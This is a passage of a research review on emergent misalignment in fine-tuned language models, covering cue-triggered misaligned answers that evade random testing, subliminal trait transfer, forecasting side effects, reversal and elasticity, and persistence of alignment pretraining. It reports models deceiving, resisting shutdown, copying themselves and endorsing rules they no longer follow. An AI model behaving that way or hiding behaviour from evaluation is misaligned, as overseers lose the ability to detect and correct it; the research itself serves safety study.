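Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, 22.3% of answers to those prompts are misaligned, and all other answers are fine. The average rate of misaligned answers is then about 0.02%. A random test of 800 prompts, with one answer each, has an 84% chance of finding none. A fixed set of questions that never includes the cue would not reveal the problem, however many answers were sampled. For the same reason, a small KL divergence from the base model on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out a large one on other prompts.

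Testers can look for such changes by adding features of the training data to their prompts, but only if they know what was in the data.

### What harmless data does

The main objection to this research is that harmless data can produce similar numbers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two odd but non-malicious datasets. One contained 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and colours, and the other contained 200 correct, practical answers that mentioned excrement, such as advice about manure. They then generated 150 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

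After training on the unpopular tastes dataset, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on the excrement dataset. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier result of 4.01% for explicitly misaligned code, so these rates alone are not enough to identify which model was trained on harmful data.

The measured rate also depends on the judge and the scoring rule. For the same answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, and with the same cut-offs, the rate was 3.72% with one judge and 8.02% with another. Including answers that scored exactly on the cut-off raised the second figure to 12.87%. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same judge and scoring rule.

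This baseline weakens any claim based on a rate of about 5% without a control, but it matters less for large effects. When Gupta and colleagues rescored a model trained on the flawed legal dataset from an earlier study, 32.71% of its answers were misaligned, more than five times either baseline. The original 20% and 6% came from a different model and judge, so subtracting 5% from them would be meaningless. The original claim depends on the difference between the models trained on insecure and secure code. Gupta and colleagues' experiment leaves that difference intact, but it shows that misaligned answers can have causes other than harmful content.

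Their experiment had no matched set of ordinary tastes or answers, so it can't show whether the odd content caused the misaligned answers or whether any fine-tuning of this model would have. They list several possible explanations, including a general weakening of safety training and a loss of capability, but don't choose between them.

The best evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and for insecure code they used secure code with different prompts. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items from outside the training subjects. For each kind they measured

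$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{base}}}{1 - r_{\text{base}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour. A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, gives 0.25. The average shift was 0.233 for the flawed datasets and −0.023 for the controls, so ordinary fine-tuning left the models slightly better behaved. The one large exception was a Ministral model trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. No other control exceeded 0.090.

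These results resolve the objection for ordinary benign data but not for odd data, because the controls contained sensible answers and Gupta and colleagues used peculiar ones. Human-written data is a further complication, because Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models trained on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, even the highest-voted ones, though they found more with the most downvoted answers.

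The group that discovered the effect has also revised its view of one control. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code does give misaligned answers when the test prompt mentions an educational purpose. The original paper had missed this. A control model that shows no misalignment on the standard questions may therefore still have changed in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues also define a dataset as "misaligned" if training on it alone causes emergent misalignment, whatever the data contains. The dataset of unpopular tastes might meet that definition, in which case the disagreement is partly about whether the effect needs a harmful cause.

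Domingues and colleagues also found that the average shift varied greatly by model, from 0.565 for the Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. They suggest that their adapters may have had little effect on the Qwen model because of its unusual architecture. The Ministral model lost almost seven percentage points of capability, which may account for part of its score.

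Some of these changes did not show up on the eight standard questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on flawed mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

### Side effects of ordinary-looking datasets

Harmless-looking data can also cause changes unrelated to malice. Models trained on outdated bird names answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century, which a developer would be unlikely to expect from reading the list. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a case from commercial training, in which a business-skills dataset for Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty.

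Researchers had found only dozens of such datasets, so Ye and colleagues automated the search. In one of their four methods, a language model writes a description of a possible dataset and another generates about 150 examples from that description. The method then fine-tunes a small model on the examples and checks for a chosen side effect, such as resisting shutdown. It keeps the descriptions that score best, makes small changes to them and repeats. The search favours datasets that look like ordinary training data and whose side effects language models fail to predict.

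The four methods together produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also worked on larger models and other model families. A set of 150 unremarkable examples can therefore change behaviour well outside its subject.

The researchers searched for these datasets deliberately, so the number they found can't be used to estimate how often this happens by accident. A dataset could also qualify with a fairly small effect, because the behaviour only had to appear in at least three test answers and at a rate above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model. A stronger judge rescored the candidates using the same stored answers. This could correct for leniency in the first judge, but not for a sample that happened to show the behaviour unusually often.

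### Traits passed on through number lists

Many curated datasets contain text written by another model, and training on such text can transmit traits that no reader could find in it. This effect is called subliminal learning. In the original demonstration, a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal generated data that never mentioned the animal, sometimes only lists of numbers. A student model trained on this data acquired the preference.

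A short calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the preference. On number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how those outputs respond to the weights. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher moves by $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The overlap between this movement and $\delta$ is

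$$\delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \delta = \eta\, \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the preference changed the teacher's number outputs at all. The calculation doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, since the step may recover other parts of $\delta$ first.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase in those cases.

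| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

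Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak. The medians exclude runs that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect across all runs is even smaller.

Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. Training on these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Removing every mention of a trait from a dataset therefore doesn't remove the trait, because a slight excess of some numbers can be enough to transmit it.

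The effect doesn't need much text either. When the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. If a developer trains a copy of a model on a small curated set that the model wrote, the copy may pick up more than the examples show. However, these experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters, and longer training on numbers also damaged the models' general language ability.

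### Forecasting side effects from the data

If side effects were predictable from the data, developers could fix a dataset before training on it. Ye and colleagues tested whether they are, using 64 of their datasets. In 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that a dataset induced. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials. Larger models weren't reliably better.

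In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set forecasters the harder task of estimating the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will increase a type of failure, such as sycophancy, significantly and by more than benign fine-tuning does. Their benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. They tested forecasters on new datasets and on the five most capable models, which they had kept out of the forecasters' training data.

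The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to predict their own behaviour did worse than chance.

The best method scored 0.801. A language model first searches the dataset and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common each failure was in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it before training. When half of the test cases were real increases, this method classified 69.7% correctly. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every case a probability of 22%, which is roughly the share of increases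 in the original test cases. The forecasts are useful for ranking datasets by risk, but too inaccurate to establish that a dataset is safe.

The two studies' results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Ye and colleagues took datasets already known to induce a behaviour and asked which behaviour each one induced. Chen and colleagues asked whether a particular failure would increase in a particular model, and it usually didn't. Their method also relies mainly on the data, although Domingues and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same datasets.

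Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behaviour in conversation. They also used the forecasting signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice test than models trained on the full collection, but they showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

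## Experiments on reversal: do models return to their pretraining behaviour?

Developers can often undo fine-tuning quickly by training the model on examples of the opposite behaviour. If a model has been fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, for example, training it on a few hundred negative ones can sharply reduce how often it writes positive ones. The model may be returning to what it learned in pretraining, or it may be learning the new examples as it learned the old ones. Either would lead to fewer positive reviews, so the drop alone doesn't show which is happening.

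In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models do return to their pretraining behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that a model goes back faster when someone reverses the training if fine-tuning had moved it further from that distribution.

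### The elasticity theorem

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program that compresses text. More probable texts take fewer bits to store, so lowering the training loss also shortens the code. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, cut off at a depth that grows with the size of the model. Down to that depth, they assume, the model learns the combined frequencies of all its datasets perfectly. For pretraining text, alignment examples and some later, disturbing data, with sizes $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, the model's distribution is then

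$$p(x) = \frac{n_1\,p_1(x) + n_2\,p_2(x) + n_3\,p_3(x)}{n_1+n_2+n_3}$$

According to the theorem, as the disturbing data grows, the model's fit to the pretraining text and its fit to the alignment examples each change in inverse proportion to the size of the corresponding dataset, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment examples changes about a million times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring (the alignment data) further than the stiff one (the pretraining data).

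The proof assumes that the pretraining set is much larger than the alignment set, which is much larger than the disturbing data. It also assumes text frequencies in the three datasets are independent and follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation, but the result depends more on independence. Suppose instead that the datasets had no texts in common, and contained 1,000,000 pretraining texts, 1,000 alignment examples and 100 disturbing texts. Adding the disturbing texts would lower the probability of every pretraining text and every alignment example by the same proportion, about 0.01%, so the size of a dataset would make no difference.

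There is also a problem with the sign. Ji and colleagues define their measure of fit as a constant minus the code length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they treat it as meaning worse compression. Suppose, in their model, that each text is independently either 0.5 or 1.5 times as common as average in each dataset, and that the pretraining set is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set. Adding a little unrelated data then worsens the fit to the pretraining text very slightly and improves the fit to the alignment examples by 1,000 times as much, because the combined distribution is almost entirely pretraining text and the unrelated data makes it more even. The sizes of these changes have the ratio that the theorem predicts, but the elasticity argument depends on the fit to the alignment examples getting worse. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because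 one of its approximations drops a term as large as the final result.

The formula also leaves out the order of training. A model that learned the combined frequencies of a million pretraining texts and 1,000 alignment examples would show the aligned behaviour about 0.1% of the time. But LIMA showed that 1,000 examples at the end of training can change nearly every answer. Recent examples therefore have an effect far out of proportion to their number. The disturbing data comes last, which could explain why it so easily overrides the effect of the alignment examples, even if pretraining plays no special role.

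The theorem is therefore weak support for elasticity, but the experiments don't depend on it.

### Forward and backward training

Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist moving away from their pretraining behaviour. They split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They had the copies answer held-out prompts, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward). If models do resist, backward training should be easier than forward training.

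The backward loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the backward loss between the first two copies was 0.1589 and the forward loss was 0.2018. Across all comparisons, the gap between the two losses ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

A consistent difference across 27 comparisons is unlikely to be chance, but it may not measure resistance. The lowest possible loss on a set of answers depends on how predictable they are, and the forward and backward runs used different answers. If the earlier copy's answers were more predictable, any model would reach a lower loss on them. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would correct for this. The experiment also tested only a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, because none of the three copies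 was the pretrained model.

### Reversing the sentiment of film reviews

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive IMDb film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first two to eight tokens of a review and let it write the rest. The model's score was the share of its continuations that a separate classifier labelled positive.

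Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. Every model's score fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, as the model nears its pretrained distribution. They found the same pattern in safety training.

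A model that starts with a higher score can fall faster without any special tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour. Suppose 200 negative reviews remove half of the gap between any model's score and a final level of 20%. A model that starts at 95% then loses 37.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 75% loses 27.5. The fall levels off for a similar reason, because a model learns less from each additional review once it predicts negative reviews well.

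This explanation can't account for the reversal in rank, because the model that started higher would stay ahead. But the positive reviews also taught the models how IMDb reviews are written. After 10,000 of them, a model may only need to learn the change in sentiment, while a model that has seen 1,000 still has to learn more of the style. The model with more prior training would then learn negative reviews faster. Training a model first on 10,000 reviews of mixed sentiment would test this, because it would teach the style without moving the model towards positive reviews.

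Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, with negative reviews first, and again found a fast initial change. They got similar results when they replaced the second stage with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on positive reviews coming first or on one training method. However, the second stage always rewarded the opposite sentiment, so a return to pretraining behaviour would still look the same as new learning.

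### Model size and length of pretraining

If pretraining causes the rebound, more pretraining should strengthen it. Ji and colleagues tested this with versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more pretraining, the score fell faster at first and more slowly later. A second set of versions, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend. The same pattern appeared with increasing model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed rebound.

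These trends fit elasticity, but they would also appear if larger or longer-trained models changed more readily in response to any data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some evidence for this for longer pretraining. It measured how strongly small perturbations affect the outcome of fine-tuning. In the language-model families MultiBERT and OLMo, longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable, possibly because the models had overfitted to their pretraining data. A less stable model might lose a recent behaviour quickly without tending to return to an older one.

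To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train each version on unrelated data and see whether its score moves towards the base model's. The experimenter could also measure how fast each version learns a behaviour that pretraining neither favours nor discourages.

### A rebound term that does not refer to pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain fast reversal by the way gradient training works. They derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$, the probability that a model's answer has some property, such as being positive. In the simplest case, the answer is a single word and training on one word changes no other word's score directly. Then

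$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(q_+ - q_-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving}}\; \underbrace{-\,S\,\|q_+\|^2 + (1-S)\,\|q_-\|^2}_{\text{rebound}}\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is the distribution of words in the training data, and $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the model's distributions over positive and negative words. The driving term is large when the training data resembles the model's positive answers more than its negative ones. The sum of squared probabilities, $\|q_+\|^2$, measures how concentrated $q_+$ is. It equals 1 if the model always uses the same positive word and 0.1 if it uses ten equally often.

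A model that answers positively 90% of the time, using ten equally common positive words and ten equally common negative words, has a rebound term of −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If it has only one positive word, the term is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, about 11 times as large. When the new training data contains every word equally often, the driving term is zero and the positive share falls in both cases, but much faster with one positive word.

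The formula doesn't include the base model's distribution, so nothing in it specifically draws the model back there. If the positive and negative answers are equally narrow, the rebound term moves the model towards 50% positive, even if the base model was positive only 10% of the time. Pretraining can still matter indirectly, by shaping the network and the answers within each group. The rebound term acts only during training, because both terms come from the same update. They cancel exactly when the training data matches the model's current distribution.

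For full answers, the formula sums the contributions from every token and includes a measure of how training at one position changes the scores at another. Huang and colleagues assume that the pattern of these influences stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. They can't measure the two terms directly in a large model, so they describe their experiments as checks that the results are consistent with the theory.

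### Reversal in both directions, and after narrow data

The researchers first trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B briefly on Alpaca so that they could follow instructions. Each later stage used 8,192 examples. Models trained on either positive or negative film reviews quickly returned to their starting scores when then trained on the opposite sentiment. Safe behaviour and emergent misalignment were similarly easy to reverse, and a few training steps on good advice sharply reduced the misalignment.

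The return was fast no matter how long the first stage lasted. Misaligned models therefore seem to be no more stable than aligned ones. This supports the idea that fine-tuned behaviour is generally easy to reverse, rather than the idea that models have a particular tendency to become unsafe.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness with four sets of refusals to harmful requests. One set repeated a single sentence, another used ten sentences, a third contained varied answers from another model, and the last contained those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores. When the researchers compared models at equal safety scores during the next stage, those trained on narrower sets also lost safety faster.

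The same happened when the second stage used Alpaca, which isn't designed to make models unsafe. This is better evidence of a rebound than training on opposite data, which directly teaches the model to reverse the behaviour. However, the models had already trained on Alpaca just before learning to refuse. Alpaca also trains models to follow instructions, which a model that refuses everything has to relearn. The models may have returned to the behaviour they learned in instruction training rather than in pretraining. Developers still have a reason to vary the wording of a curated set, since a behaviour learned from one fixed sentence seems easier to lose.

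### Faster relearning after an apparent reversal

A model can return to its original sentiment score without returning to its original distribution. Suppose a base model describes films with four equally common words, two positive ("superb" and "pleasant") and two negative. It is trained on positive reviews that mostly say "superb", then on negative reviews until its positive share is back at 50%. It may now say "superb" 45% of the time and "pleasant" 5%. Another training step on "superb" would then raise the positive share by 0.185$\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which is about 1.5 times the 0.125$\eta$ increase for the base model.

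Huang and colleagues tested for this effect by training the models on the original behaviour again in a third stage. They varied the length of the first stage and started the third once the score had returned to the base model's level. The scores had to match within half a percentage point for sentiment and safety, and within three points for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster in all four settings: positive reviews, negative reviews, safety and emergent misalignment.

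The researchers also measured the probability the reversed models gave the first-stage texts. The table shows the mean log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, in nats, averaged over three runs. Values closer to zero indicate that the model gave the texts a higher probability.

| First-stage texts | Base model | 128 steps, then reversal | 256 steps, then reversal | 512 steps, then reversal | 1,024 steps, then reversal |
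|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

None of the reversed models returned to the base model's value. Under the model trained for 1,024 steps on positive reviews, a typical 100-token passage from those reviews was still about 300,000 times as likely as under the base model, even after a full reversal of the score. This is strong evidence against a complete return to pretraining, because Ji and colleagues themselves measure elasticity by compression, which depends on the same probabilities. A partial return is still possible, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

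The table is less clear about what remained from the first stage. Training on negative reviews also teaches a model how people write about films, which makes positive reviews more likely. A base model trained only on the negative reviews would show how much of the gain comes from this shared style. Reversal may also take longer after a longer first stage, so the models in the right-hand columns may have been trained on more reviews in total. Shared style is less likely to explain the result for the safe answers, because another model wrote them and the unsafe answers used for the reversal came from an existing dataset.

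General familiarity with film reviews could also explain some of the faster relearning. Even so, a score at the base model's level doesn't show that the effects of the earlier training are gone, because two models can pass the same test but differ in how quickly further training would make them fail it.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) pretrains small networks on sequences from a formal grammar that has several interchangeable ways to expand each symbol. It then fine-tunes them on sequences that use only some of those expansions. Because the experimenters wrote the grammar, they know the exact pretraining distribution and which parts of it the fine-tuning data left out. This should make it easier to check exactly which pretraining behaviour returns.

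### Distance from the pretrained model

For ordinary language models, the pretrained model can serve as the reference. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions and measured the fine-tuned models' KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned versions. They compared three sets of 3,000 examples from the same collection. The first contained the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, the second contained examples with medium-sized gradients, and the third was random.

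| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: from pretrained | Qwen2.5-7B: from aligned | Llama-3.1-8B: from pretrained | Llama-3.1-8B: from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, training on the examples with the largest gradients gave an output distribution closer to the pretrained model's and further from the aligned model's. It also weakened safety the most. The data wasn't chosen to oppose the alignment training, so this is more direct evidence of movement towards the pretrained model than a falling sentiment score is. But the Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so any return was far from complete.

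The examples with the largest gradients came mostly from tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the aligned models tended to write at length. Learning to answer briefly would move a model away from its aligned version, and could move it closer to the pretrained model if that model also wrote short answers. The smaller divergence may therefore partly reflect a change of format.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples push the weights back towards their pretrained values, using the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given part of the network. In some final-layer components, the largest gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained values than medium gradients did. For one component of the Qwen model, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 compared with 0.104, where 1 would mean the same direction. The middle layers showed no difference.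 The researchers call this support preliminary, and such a small difference can't establish that a return to pretraining causes the loss of alignment.

### Realigning misaligned models

Emergent misalignment allows a different test, because the harmful training usually started from a finished assistant, not a pretrained model. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on good examples in batches of four. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned (one ambiguous answer). After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were.

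On a wider set of test prompts, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse the original fine-tuning.

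The mixture account of fine-tuning predicts this difference. Correct health advice is evidence against a model that gives harmful answers of every kind, but not against one that gives them only in contexts involving code, like the models Dubiński and colleagues produced with mixed data. A model that scores low after realignment on a different subject therefore still needs further tests on the original one.

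These results don't fit a simple version of elasticity, in which the model returns to its pretrained distribution. That return would not by itself restore assistant behaviour, since GPT-4o acquired much of it after pretraining. The model may instead have returned to its most recent earlier state, or it may have learned from the new examples to give good answers. The speed of realignment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

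The speed of realignment is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with adapters, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. The model appeared to realign within 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again, so realignment seemed both fast and durable.

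Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that much of the apparent rapid realignment was due to answer length, although they still observed realignment soon after the correction. Therefore, 40 examples is not a reliable estimate of how much good data a misaligned model needs. It was also the point at which they first saved a copy of the model during realignment, so the original change may have taken even fewer examples.

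Longer answers could have this effect because they contain more tokens to learn from, and the model may also learn to associate safety with length. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues' health and code examples came from a different process, so the problem may not affect their results. But it applies to reversal experiments in general, because the two sets of examples usually differ in more than the behaviour under study. Matching the two sets for length, format and style would show how much of the reversal comes from the behaviour itself.

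## Experiments on persistence through ordinary further training

Developers usually train a model further to add a skill such as coding, and customers do so to adapt it to their own documents. The new data usually has little to do with the behaviour the model was taught earlier, and it seldom teaches the opposite. In experiments with such unrelated data, the share of the earlier change that survived has ranged from almost none to nearly all.

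### Documents added during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the training data before any fine-tuning began. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. Some models were also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. In the aligned documents the AI acts well, for example by reporting a security hole it could have used to copy itself, while in the misaligned documents it does the opposite. Both kinds were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and fiction, and made up about 1% of the training tokens.

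The researchers tested the models on 2,671 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained without synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents.

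All the models then went through identical post-training, which consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and then direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless (last column of the table), the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

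| Synthetic documents | Tokens of documents | After pretraining | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% | 21% |
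| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Without the instruction, the gap between the first two models shrank from 36 percentage points to 22, so about 60% of it remained. The post-training data included safety examples, but they mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests. They did little to train the models directly against the behaviours in the test, such as deception and seeking power.

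The documents made up only one per cent of the data, but they contained 5.5 billion tokens, about 11,000 times as many as a curated set of 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The experiment is good evidence that a change made on this scale can last, but it doesn't show that a small curated set would have the same effect.

After post-training with the instruction, a model that saw the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of training, kept about 80% of the benefit of seeing them from the start. Without the instruction, it kept only half. Adding the same 500 million tokens of documents in a short extra stage after midtraining, with an equal amount of replayed text, worked better. The misaligned documents had a lasting effect only when they came late. When they were included throughout pretraining, post-training left the model less misaligned than one that had never seen them. Tice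 and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The effects of ordinary differences in pretraining data also partly survive fine-tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. Across 20 benchmarks, the correlation between the models' accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.59 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.49 for those with 240 million. It was higher for science and common-sense questions than for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each benchmark's correlation is calculated from only nine models, so the averages are more reliable than the individual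 values.

### A test for elasticity with unrelated data

Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity by training the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming answers and multiple-choice questions. If the models were elastic, their rates of misaligned choices should have drifted back towards the levels at the end of pretraining. For example, the rate for the model trained with misaligned documents throughout should have risen from 27% towards 51%. The researchers found no such drift with any pretraining mix, and the rates generally stayed where post-training had left them.

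Ji and colleagues reported elasticity in film-review experiments that ended with training on the opposite sentiment. A drift towards the old level is much easier to interpret after training on Python answers, because these don't teach a model to resist shutdown.

Ji and colleagues also used much less data, fine-tuning on at most 10,000 reviews before reversing the sentiment. Post-training here used about 4 billion tokens, or one for every 140 in pretraining. Their theorem ties the strength of elasticity to the ratio between pretraining and fine-tuning data, so it predicts a much weaker effect here. The extra training also included multiple-choice questions from midtraining, which may have kept the models' answers stable on a multiple-choice test. The result therefore counts against a general pull back towards pretrained behaviour, but doesn't rule one out for a behaviour learned from a few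 thousand examples.

Persistence through unrelated training also didn't make the models resistant to harmful training. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced emergent misalignment in every model, including the one trained on aligned documents.

### Benign data that erases a behaviour

Harmless data can undo a fine-tuned behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started from two public versions of Qwen3-32B trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, such as the model copying itself to another server in a simulated workplace. One version had only been fine-tuned on example answers, while the other had first been midtrained on documents about the philosophy. They then trained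 both versions on general instructions with answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written.

At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. The midtrained version had also seen more data about the philosophy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

The source of the answers may explain why this training did so much more damage than the Python data. The answers came from Qwen3-32B, so training on them could pull both versions back towards the original, as in subliminal learning. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test this explanation, which could be done by repeating the experiment with the same prompts but answers from an unrelated model.

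Midtraining gave much less protection in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model midtrained to seek profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

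The mixture account of fine-tuning explains how so few examples could outweigh so many documents. The ambiguous assignments favour neither motive, while each of the 164 others is evidence against the charter. On this view, what the later data implies about the behaviour matters more than its quantity.

The loss would have been easy to miss because, in conversation, the model trained on the 164 conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them.

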